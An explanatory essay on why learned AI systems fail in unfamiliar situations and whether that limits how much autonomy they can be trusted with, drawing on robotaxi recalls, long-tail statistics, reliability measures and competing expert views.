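# Failure in Unfamiliar Situations and the Limits of Trustworthy AI Autonomy

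## Unfamiliar inputs, autonomy and trust: the basic ideas

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn their behaviour from examples. Developers gather a large amount of data, such as labelled photographs, driving records or text from the web, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its outputs fit that data. The trained system usually works well on new cases that resemble the examples. On cases that differ from them, it may work just as well or fail badly, even if it fits the training data well.

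Many engineers and researchers conclude from this that people should not let such systems act unsupervised above a certain level of responsibility, especially where mistakes would be serious or the work is new. Critics answer that people fail in new situations too, that operators can limit a system to conditions like those it was trained in, and that catching failures in time may work as well as preventing them. The argument needs a few terms, and driving can illustrate most of them.

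### What counts as unfamiliar

A system's training distribution is the mix of situations its training data came from, including how often each occurs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from conditions that the training data did not represent. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. If a company trains a self-driving car on data from a desert city and then operates it in a rainy one, the change in conditions is a distribution shift, and a wet street is an OOD input.

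In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Koopman imagines driving data that falls into two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. Software might use such data to judge how slippery the road is. After the rain stops, the road is damp but has no puddles, a condition that lies between the clusters. The software may treat the damp road as fully dry or fully wet, more or less arbitrarily, even though a damp road needs its own response.

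A flooded or frozen road lies far outside both clusters, and the data offer no basis for extrapolating to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the software detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt. The filing doesn't explain why the software responded wrongly to water it had detected. Floods may have been missing from the training data, or something else may have gone wrong.

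In Koopman's third, less obvious case, a dry road is occasionally slippery because of oil, sand or a spilled liquid. Such roads are part of normal driving, so a statistician would call them in-distribution, but they are so rare that the data contain none. Because the software learned only from the data, the practical effect is the same, and the definition of an OOD input given above covers this case too. This gap is harder to fix than a lack of damp roads, which a crew can go out and record once an engineer notices they are missing. Even a perfectly representative collection of ordinary driving would miss most of the rare slippery patches and many other rare things. Engineers call this the long tail (or heavy tail), a very large set of situations that are each rare but together make up a share of experience too large to ignore. The shape of the tail determines how large that share is and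 how slowly more data shrinks it.

Unfamiliarity in this sense is relative to the data, and human intuitions about what is unusual are a poor guide to it. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Apparently its data included no rainy days or construction zones, so it contained few yellow raincoats or safety vests, although both are familiar sights to people.

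Koopman goes further, arguing that, barring an equipment fault, any mistake by a driverless car shows by definition that the car met something under-represented in its training. That may be a healthy rule for an engineering team, because it stops the team from dismissing an incident as a freak event. It is less useful for working out how risky unfamiliar situations are. If every failure counts as proof of unfamiliarity, then "systems fail in unfamiliar situations" is true whatever happens on the road. The claim is informative only if one can identify an unfamiliar input without checking whether the system failed on it. Systems do make mistakes on familiar inputs, and they handle many unfamiliar ones correctly.

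Identifying unfamiliar inputs is hardest for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents, because their training data cover so much of the written record that hardly anyone can say what is missing. Researchers often get round this by creating unfamiliar inputs themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained only on simple stories written by GPT-4, which contain almost no spelling mistakes, and then adds typos to a varying share of the words. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on programming in esoteric languages, with mainstream languages as the familiar baseline. Both methods define unfamiliarity clearly but lose some realism, since typos in children's stories are quite unlike the situations that make people worry about autonomous systems.

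### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar combination

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar things in a new way, which is called compositional novelty. Koopman illustrates this with a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian, all of which any decent set of driving data will contain. In one scene, the pole is fixed in the ground and a person is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, wait for the person to cross if they seem to intend to, and then go. In the other scene, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to the side marked "slow". The two scenes look nearly identical but call for different behaviour. The clues that separate them (a high-visibility jacket, the foot of the pole touching the road, a construction zone that may be out of sight round a corner) are also ordinary things, and any of them may be absent.

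The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts, so even a long list of known objects is weak evidence of how many scenes a system can handle.

Waymo's cars failed in a similar way around school buses in the autumn of 2025. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software did this, but it also had features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped or began to stop for a bus, then drove on while its signals were still active, after the software computed that the car might be impeding the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it recalled 3,067 vehicles. Each behaviour was sensible alone. This case differs from the stop sign because a loading school bus is a common sight and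 the conflict was between two aims within the software, but both failures came from a combination rather than a strange object.

### Gaps and structural failures

Some failures go away with more data. If a self-driving car handles damp roads badly because its training data has no examples of them, adding recordings of damp roads may well fix the problem. A structural failure, by contrast, keeps coming back in new forms because of how the system learns.

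A toy problem from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) illustrates the difference precisely. The task is to accept a string of zeros and ones only if it consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. The training data are all strings of up to four digits, with the right answers. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a learner could settle on the rule "accept 01 and 0011, reject everything else". This shortcut makes no errors on the training data or on any test limited to strings of the same lengths, but it wrongly rejects 000111, which is longer than any training string.

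Suppose the developers respond by adding all strings of up to six digits to the training data. A learner that can only build lists will add 000111 to its list and then fail at eight digits. Its failure is structural, because however many times the developers extend the data, it will fail at the next length. But a learner that can also represent counting, and that prefers short rules to long ones, may switch to the rule "equal numbers" once its list is longer than that rule. If it does, more data has solved the problem. Both learners fail in the same way on 000111 at first, so developers can seldom tell whether a failure is structural from a single mistake and have to see what happens after the repair.

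*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly separates language models' fundamental failures, which are intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many tasks, from domain-specific limitations and from robustness issues, where small changes in wording change the result. The survey counts as fundamental a tendency to stick to learned patterns after the context has changed, which the studies it reviews trace to the attention mechanism and to training on next-word prediction. It also notes that biases developers have reduced in one context often re-emerge in another, as the list-builder's errors do. Still, "fundamental" is a judgment about one way of building systems at one time. According to the survey, GPT-3 largely failed tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, while later models pass many of the standard versions, though small changes to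 the tests can still easily make them fail.

The school bus problem shows how hard the diagnosis is outside a toy example. Waymo updated every affected car in November 2025. A year later the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Koopman suspects, though he calls this speculation, that bad habits are hard to remove with end-to-end learning, in which a single training process shapes everything from camera image to driving behaviour. At least one of the later incidents had a quite different cause, involving a person.

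### Degrees of delegation

How much a failure matters depends on who is in a position to stop it. Three degrees of delegation cover most arrangements:

- A person approves each action before it takes effect, as when a programmer reads and accepts each change that a coding assistant proposes.
- A person reviews exceptions. The system acts alone in routine cases, and a person looks only at those that the system or a separate monitor has flagged.
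- Nobody checks. People may read the logs afterwards, but no one stands between the output and its consequences.

Engineers have used finer scales since Sheridan and Verplank devised one with ten levels for remote-controlled undersea work, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, which are systems that produce text and also take actions with software tools. The levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is blocked or reaches a risky step, and an observer can only watch.

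Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the system can do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised. So neither a finding that systems fail in unfamiliar situations nor growing capability settles by itself how much autonomy they should have. People choose the level of autonomy, and they can choose different levels for different tasks.

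Robotaxis run mostly at the middle degree. No one sits at the wheel, but a car can send a question to a remote human. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation board, describes a case in which the human answered wrongly. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out, and sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus as children were boarding. The car had stopped and sent the question to a human, as advocates of human review would want, but review of exceptions works only if the system flags the right cases and a person then decides them correctly.

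### Capability, reliability and trustworthiness

Capability is whether a system can do a task. Reliability is how often it succeeds over repeated attempts and how predictable its failures are. A system is trustworthy for a job when there is good evidence that it is reliable enough to do it.

Two agents can have the same average success rate but differ in reliability. Suppose both succeed in 90% of attempts on a set of ten tasks. The first succeeds nine times out of ten on every task, while the second always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth. A user of the second agent soon learns which task not to delegate, but a user of the first can't predict which attempts will fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference with a consistency score, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate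 on each task. The first agent scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. The first agent also has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of doing the same task correctly five times in a row.

Consistency is one of four dimensions they take from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. The other three are robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness is stable performance when conditions change. Predictability includes calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. They use safety narrowly, to mean a limit on how bad failures are.

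Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They repeated the tests with reworded instructions and deliberate tool faults. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and hardly any on the assistant tasks. Most models coped well with the tool faults, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Two benchmarks are a narrow base, and the overall score depends on weights the researchers chose, so it is more certain that reliability lagged behind accuracy than by how much. They conclude that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably otherwise may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

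Trustworthiness also requires evidence. Even if a system is reliable, nobody is entitled to rely on it until it has been tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. They count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person. They also argue that evidence goes out of date whenever someone changes the model, the instructions or the tools. The first school bus recall supports this last point. Waymo's software already had the features for making way for priority vehicles, but the fault began with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users, so earlier miles without the fault were poor evidence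 about the new version.

Safety engineers usually present such evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, see a difficulty in limiting the argument to a given environment. A human operator keeps the machine within that environment, as a pilot does by declining to fly into a storm. An autonomous system has to do this itself, and has to respond acceptably when the environment changes without warning. Trustworthy autonomy therefore requires evidence about behaviour at and beyond the edge of the tested conditions, where test results are scarcest.

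## The argument from failure to a ceiling, step by step

Writers who infer a limit on autonomy from failures in unfamiliar situations seldom set out every step. In full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures in unfamiliar situations persist, however much data and training developers add.
2. High-stakes or open-ended work contains unfamiliar situations.
3. Failures in them are often severe, and often come without warning.
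4. Nobody can push the rate of harmful failures below what the stakes allow.
5. So there is a ceiling: a level of responsibility above which people should not delegate work to AI systems without supervision.

A crash in San Francisco in March 2023 illustrates premise 3. A Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, even though its laser sensor had detected the bus correctly. The engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that the software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the sensor data that contradicted this estimate. Failures like this are hard to catch because the software has already discarded the evidence against its estimate.

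The argument depends most on premise 4, which people often skip. Even if failures persist, occur in important work and do serious harm, they could still be rare, and a ceiling depends on how often they happen.

### Risk per task

The expected loss from unfamiliar situations in a single task is

risk per task = q × f × (1 − d) × L

where q is the chance that the task involves an unfamiliar case, f is the chance that the system fails in such a case, d is the chance that someone or something catches the failure in time, and L is the average loss when nobody does.

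Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks involve something unfamiliar (q = 0.02), the agent fails in 30% of those (f = 0.3), and checks catch 90% of the failures (d = 0.9). The chance of a harmful failure is 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0006, or 6 in every 10,000 tasks. That may be fine for drafting routine letters. If only one harmful failure in a million tasks is acceptable, and q and f stay the same, the checks can miss at most one failure in 6,000, so d must be at least about 0.99983.

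Going from 6 in 10,000 to one in a million takes a 600-fold reduction, but it needn't all come from better checks. If the operator makes unfamiliar cases ten times rarer and the developer makes failures in them ten times rarer, the checks need only a sixfold improvement, from missing 10% of failures to missing about 1.7%. However, changing one factor can change another. A filter that removes the easily recognised unfamiliar cases lowers q, but the cases it lets through may be the ones in which failures are hardest to detect.

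Familiar cases add a separate term, with its own failure rate, detection rate and loss. If the agent in the example also fails on one familiar task in a thousand, and the same checks apply, that adds about one harmful failure in 10,000 tasks. This is only a seventh of the new total, but it is roughly a hundred times the one-in-a-million target, so the agent would miss the target even if it handled every unfamiliar case perfectly.

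The three main replies affect different parts of the argument. Keeping a system to familiar conditions lowers q, and detecting failures in time raises d. The reply that people also fail in unfamiliar situations concerns the acceptable rate in premise 4, not the calculation's four factors. If a person doing the same work would cause ten harmful failures in 10,000 tasks, an agent that causes six is an improvement, provided the losses are similar. Developers can also lower f with better training, or lower L by limiting how much damage one mistake can do.

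### Why persistence does not settle the size

A patient enough tester could find a failing input both for a system whose q × f is 6 in 1,000 and for one whose q × f is 6 in a billion. "Some failures persist" is true of both, but for most purposes only the first system is worrying.

A system can have endless new kinds of failure and still pose only a tiny risk. If the most common kind of unfamiliar situation causes half of a system's failures, the next kind a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on without end, then fixing the ten most common kinds leaves infinitely many others, but together they cause only 1/1,024 of the original failures. With a heavy tail, the remainder shrinks far more slowly, which is why Koopman thinks rare situations may impose a ceiling. Failures persist in both cases, so their persistence doesn't show which case applies to a system.

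### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Premise 1 held up in late 2026, at least in a loose form. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models from leading companies on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related questions, with each family built from a seed question. The researchers kept a seed only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

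The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the exam's stricter main measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on every one of four attempts. The five models passed 85.8% of families on average by that measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They passed every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

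Under the strict measure, a family passes only if all sixteen answers are correct. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors at random, would pass about 61% of families. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families, which makes them easier for users to predict.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, these included misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions (58%), so visual errors are somewhat over-represented. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with pictures than with text.

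The exam is weaker evidence about novelty. Because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that models had failed, its error rates probably overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. They also did not select questions for being unlike the training data, and a steaming mug is a familiar object. The exam therefore shows that the best models still make elementary mistakes, but not that unfamiliarity causes them, and it cannot be used to estimate q × f for any job.

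### A proof of an absolute limit

People who conclude that there is a ceiling may mean different things by it:

- An absolute ceiling applies to every possible system, however people build it.
- A ceiling relative to a domain applies to some jobs and leaves others open.
- A temporary ceiling lasts until someone finds better methods.
- A ceiling on what people can demonstrate applies where a system may well be safe enough, but nobody has the evidence to show it.

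One ceiling can be of several kinds at once, and an argument for one kind may do nothing for another.

The best candidate for an absolute ceiling is a theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025). It states that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once, with each property strictly defined. A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know". A group of people trust a system if they assume it is accurate, with or without good grounds. A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

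The proof adapts results by Gödel and Turing on the limits of logic and computation. Suppose an AI system A judges whether computer programs always finish running and, for simplicity, that A itself always finishes. Someone can then write a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers "G always finishes", G runs for ever. If A answers anything else, G stops at once. An accurate A can never answer "G always finishes", because G would then run for ever. So A answers something else, and G stops. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can therefore prove that G always finishes, but A can never give that answer. Training A to handle G doesn't help, because someone can write a new G around the improved version.

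The human proof depends on trust, because a person who is unsure whether A is accurate can't complete the reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan also prove versions of the result for planning and for checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state. In another version, the system only has to be calibrated to within 25 percentage points, but it still always abstains on some program that provably stops with at least 99% probability.

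The theorem limits how much an accurate system can solve, not how much people can safely delegate to it. An accurate system abstains when it meets G, and the risk formula does not count an abstention as a harmful failure. The theorem is therefore compatible with letting an accurate system act unsupervised on everything it does answer. In practice, though, abstaining can be a harmful failure. IEEE Spectrum describes driverless cars that stopped when they could not resolve a situation and blocked emergency vehicles.

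It also leaves q open. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that the result is worst-case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest, more speculatively, that general-purpose systems might encounter self-referential questions in practice. Under their definition, a single wrong answer makes a system inaccurate, so the main theorem doesn't apply to any of the models tested on Humanity's First Exam.

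### Ceilings for particular jobs

Cummings's ceiling depends on the kind of reasoning a job requires. Cummings, in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, describes a ladder with four rungs, on which each rung builds on those below and involves more uncertainty:

- Skill covers actions that become automatic with training, such as keeping a drone in balanced flight.
- Rules are stored procedures, such as flying within a set area and taking pictures.
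- Knowledge is needed when no established rule fits and someone has to use judgment.
- Expertise is needed under the greatest uncertainty, and takes imagination and quick mental simulation of what might happen.

She thinks existing automation handles skills and rules very reliably in drones, but that no drone can handle knowledge or expertise, and that generative AI doesn't supply either. In 2023 a Russian jet flew close to an American MQ-9 drone, dumped fuel on it and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rules for protecting itself, and the communication delay kept its remote operators from stepping in. Her example of expertise is from the 1991 Gulf War, when the United States bombed a plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. American officials said it made biological weapons. Whoever decides on such a strike has to consider what the plant used to make, whether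 the Iraqis could have converted it, and whether the sign was a trick.

In terms of the formula, work on the upper rungs has a high q, and in weapons it also has a very high L. But the ladder doesn't give a value for f, because it sorts tasks by the reasoning they demand of a person, and a system might do a task on the knowledge rung well in some other way. The MQ-9 was lost because a rule was missing, so its loss is poor evidence of what a learned system would do. Much of Cummings's evidence about language models comes from GPT-4, a 2023 model that planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts in one study she cites. The models of late 2026 are far more capable.

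Her ceiling is also temporary. She doesn't expect anyone to eliminate hallucinations (outputs that a system makes up), but she would lift the prohibition once developers could reliably predict them and had real-world test facilities. So she expects f to stay above zero and hopes for progress on d. For example, if shadows in tunnels make a car detect objects that aren't there, brighter headlights might help. Until then, people would have to catch the failures. She thinks this wouldn't work for weapons, because engagements are too fast and overloaded operators tend to accept whatever the machine recommends. For cars, she wants stronger regulation and explicitly rejects a ban.

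She also sees a difficulty for her own position. Developers learned how often cars brake hard for no visible reason (phantom braking) only after putting them on the road. Systems too unreliable to use unsupervised may need exposure to the real world to become reliable, so she wants test ranges where they can get it under controlled conditions.

### Ceilings on present methods

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that no one can list all the unusual things that happen in a complicated world, and that current machine learning copes badly with whatever is missing from its data. However much data a car gets, he writes, "there's always something new". A person who has seldom seen a parade can still reason that there are a lot of people about and wait, but a car that has stored examples of individual pedestrians may fail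 to interpret the crowd. He expects the same problem in medicine, virtual assistants and home robots.

Marcus has made this argument since 1998, as he recalls in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* in Communications of the ACM. In an interview with the same publication, he describes it as the difference between approximating a function and learning it. In the toy problem with zeros and ones, the learner that could only build lists had approximated the function.

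His own record also shows that a type of failure can persist while the risk it poses changes. In 2016 he named snow and rain among the conditions that were difficult for driverless cars. By 2023 he accepted that such weather was less of a problem, but maintained that edge cases remained. He was probably right both times, but the risk had changed in between, and we can't measure that change by whether edge cases still exist.

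In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus favours systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, which he considers a stronger starting point for generalization. The ceiling he argues for would therefore rise if developers adopted such methods.

AI's mathematical results in late 2026 challenge Marcus's 2016 remark that such systems are "just memorizing things", because a system can't memorise a proof that doesn't exist yet. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) replies that the results could be a real step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of the proof checker Lean in a field where software can verify answers. The second possibility fits the formula well. A proof checker brings d close to 1, so a system can succeed in mathematics even if most of its attempts fail. Few other jobs have such a checker. After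 Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude, Marcus (2026) stressed in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that the proof had taken months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician.

### Ceilings on what people can show

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that reliability in consequential work grows much more slowly, a difference they call the capability-reliability gap. The game-playing program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because safety limited how far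 each round could go beyond the last.

Tests can also mislead. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. This revealed the answer in the test data but couldn't help predict sepsis before a doctor had spotted it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such difficulties to keep the spread of AI slow wherever mistakes could do serious harm. Their analysis excludes military uses, so it doesn't contradict Cummings on weapons.

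Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action. They think this wastes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without really checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They see many other forms of control between that and full delegation, including audits, live monitoring, fail-safes, restricted access and reversible actions. Monitoring raises d, while restricted access and reversible actions lower L. Such controls can justify more autonomy for a system with the same f, so the ceiling depends partly on them.

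They predict that market forces will bring most of this about, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This evidence covers only a few companies, and Tesla's outcome was still open when they wrote. The prediction fails when others bear the cost of a company's neglect. In their own examples from mining, steamboats and meatpacking, companies neglected safety until regulators made them pay. An AI company that bears only part of L has a similar incentive to delegate more than the full risk would justify, which is one reason they want regulation as well.

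## How many rare situations remain unseen

More data lowers q, the chance that a task involves something unfamiliar. How quickly q falls depends on how probability is spread among rare situations, so two systems that fail equally often today can improve at very different rates as they get more data.

### Koopman's two worlds

Koopman's (2018) slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compare two imaginary worlds. In both, a self-driving car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, so developers who test it for a billion miles see about 1,000 surprises. They fix every problem they find.

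In one world there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. Each kind appears about ten times during the test. If surprises arrive at random, the chance that a given kind never appears is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so the developers may be able to find and fix all 100 kinds.

In the other world there are 100,000 kinds of dangerous surprise, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. Nearly all of the 1,000 surprises are then of different kinds, so the test reveals only about 1% of the kinds. After the developers fix all of those, the car still meets a dangerous surprise every 1.01 million miles.

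Koopman calls this the heavy tail ceiling. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the vehicles and fixing each failure. He does not claim to have measured the tail, and he puts a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide.

The ceiling in his example is a practical one, since enough driving would remove it. After a trillion miles, every kind of rare situation in the second world would also have appeared about ten times. But Waymo (2026) put its total at nearly 200 million driverless miles, about one five-thousandth of that distance.

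### Estimating the unseen share

Koopman could choose the number of kinds, but real developers don't know it. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, developed a way to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new kind without knowing the total number of kinds. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of cases seen.

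The share of cases whose kind appears only once in the data estimates the unseen share, which is the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. This works because those are the cases that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. As Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2014) recount in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, the expected unseen share after n cases exactly equals the expected number of kinds seen once among n + 1 cases, divided by n + 1.

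In Koopman's second world, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, which gives a correct estimate that 99% of future surprises will be new. In his first world, every kind that appears in the test will almost certainly appear more than once, so the estimate is close to zero.

The risk of meeting an unseen kind of situation can be small even when many kinds remain unseen. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes how the naturalist Corbet trapped 118 butterfly species once each, 74 twice and 44 three times. The chance that his next butterfly would be a new species can be estimated by dividing the 118 species trapped once by the total number of butterflies he trapped. The species he trapped up to 15 times already account for 2,029 butterflies, so that chance was below 6%. A related formula by Good and Toulmin predicts that he would have found about 75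 new species if he had kept trapping for the same length of time again.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that every method for estimating the unseen share has some distribution on which its percentage error stays large however much data one collects. Their proof uses pairs of thin-tailed distributions that can produce identical data, even though the unseen share is 1.4 times as large in one as in the other.

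Good–Turing works when the tail follows a power law, the standard mathematical model of a heavy tail. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), almost no other method could converge faster. Developers can therefore measure the heavy tails that Koopman worries about better than other tails.

### How slowly a heavy tail shrinks

In a power-law tail, the probability of the kth most common kind is proportional to k^(−1/α), where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α means a heavier tail. After n observations, the number of kinds seen exactly once grows roughly as n^α, as *Finite sample properties of the mean occupancy counts and probabilities* (2016) sets out. Dividing that number by n gives the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share, which therefore falls roughly as n^(α − 1).

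| α | Unseen share left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the unseen share | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
| 0.7 | 50% | 10 times as much | about 2,150 times as much |
| 0.9 | 79% | about 1,000 times as much | 10 billion times as much |

Collecting ten times the data removes about two thirds of the unseen share when α is 0.5, but only about a fifth when α is 0.9. At 0.5, a large company can make real progress by collecting more.

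Learning may be slower still, because one example of a kind is often not enough. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) consider a learner whose training signal is also noisy, since there are many valid ways to drive through a scene and the data show only one. They calculate that the exponent for the learner's error is half the exponent for the unseen share. With α at 0.8, the unseen share falls as n^(−0.2) but the error falls only as n^(−0.1), so cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million would take 10⁴⁰ times as much data. They work for Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and use this result to argue for its own method, but the 10⁴⁰ figure follows from the exponent.

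### What counts as one kind

All these estimates depend on how finely one divides situations into kinds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting by activity, such as walking or climbing stairs, gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement as well gave 78. Each finer division put a larger share of the same recordings into kinds with few examples.

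When another set of recordings was divided still more finely, about 95% fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and infer that the pattern is general. This inference seems too strong, because almost any small sample will produce such a figure if it is divided finely enough, and the researchers chose how finely to divide it.

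Novel combinations make the problem worse, because 20 yes-or-no features already give more than a million possible scenes. If scenes are divided finely enough, nearly every drive is new, yet most drives go well. A combination matters for risk only if it changes how the system performs. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) make this distinction in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, using the example of an icy road with a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. If the car can handle all of these together without special design work, they don't count the scene as an edge case, however rare it is. For estimating risk, then, a useful "kind" is a group of situations that the system either handles in every case or fails in every case.

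Good–Turing also assumes that the next case comes from the same mix as the earlier ones. A new city or a new type of vehicle on the road changes the mix. If 1% of next year's surprises will involve things that don't exist yet, no amount of data from this year can bring the unseen share below 1%. Surprises may also occur together. Koopman, Kane and Black mention Halloween costumes, blizzards and wildfires, which can affect many cars in a fleet on the same day, before anyone can fix the first failure.

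### Whether each kind has to be seen

The most important reply to Koopman is that a system may handle situations that it has never met. His arithmetic assumes that each fix cures only the kind of surprise that prompted it. (It also assumes that the fix works, which was not always true of robotaxis.)

Suppose the 100,000 kinds in his second world fall into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing any member of a family fixes the rest. A billion test miles would then reveal about 63% of the families, and the car would go 2.7 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. If there were only 100 families, the second world would be as safe after testing as the first. The number of families therefore matters most, and it depends on both the world and how well the system generalizes.

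Koopman wrote in 2018 that hypothesizing classes of unusual situations from road data would help, but he doubts that it helps enough.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, work out what a system must know to generalize this well. They consider an agent that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Then something in the environment changes. The agent's regret is the gap between its average score and the best average score possible after the change.

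"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent makes near-optimal decisions (has low regret) under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an approximately correct causal model of that environment can be extracted from its decisions. The model specifies which variables affect which others and how strongly. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model. To extract it, an experimenter mixes different changes in varying proportions and records the proportion at which the agent's choice flips. Each flip gives information about the underlying probabilities, and enough of them determine the whole model. The converse also holds, because anyone with an accurate causal model can work out a good decision after any of these changes.

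One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. The treatment may have cured some diseases and caused side effects, so the same symptoms now call for different judgments. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, and so has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

This result offers a way past the ceiling, since a few causal mechanisms can produce an enormous number of combinations. A system that has learned the mechanisms doesn't need an example of each combination. But it may not learn them from more data of the usual sort. Observing that two things occur together generally doesn't show which causes which, however many observations there are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention cars that learn to stop or go by copying the drivers around them instead of responding to the actual cause. In ordinary traffic the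 two rules nearly always lead to the same action, so a million more ordinary junctions may do little to correct a car that has learned the wrong one.

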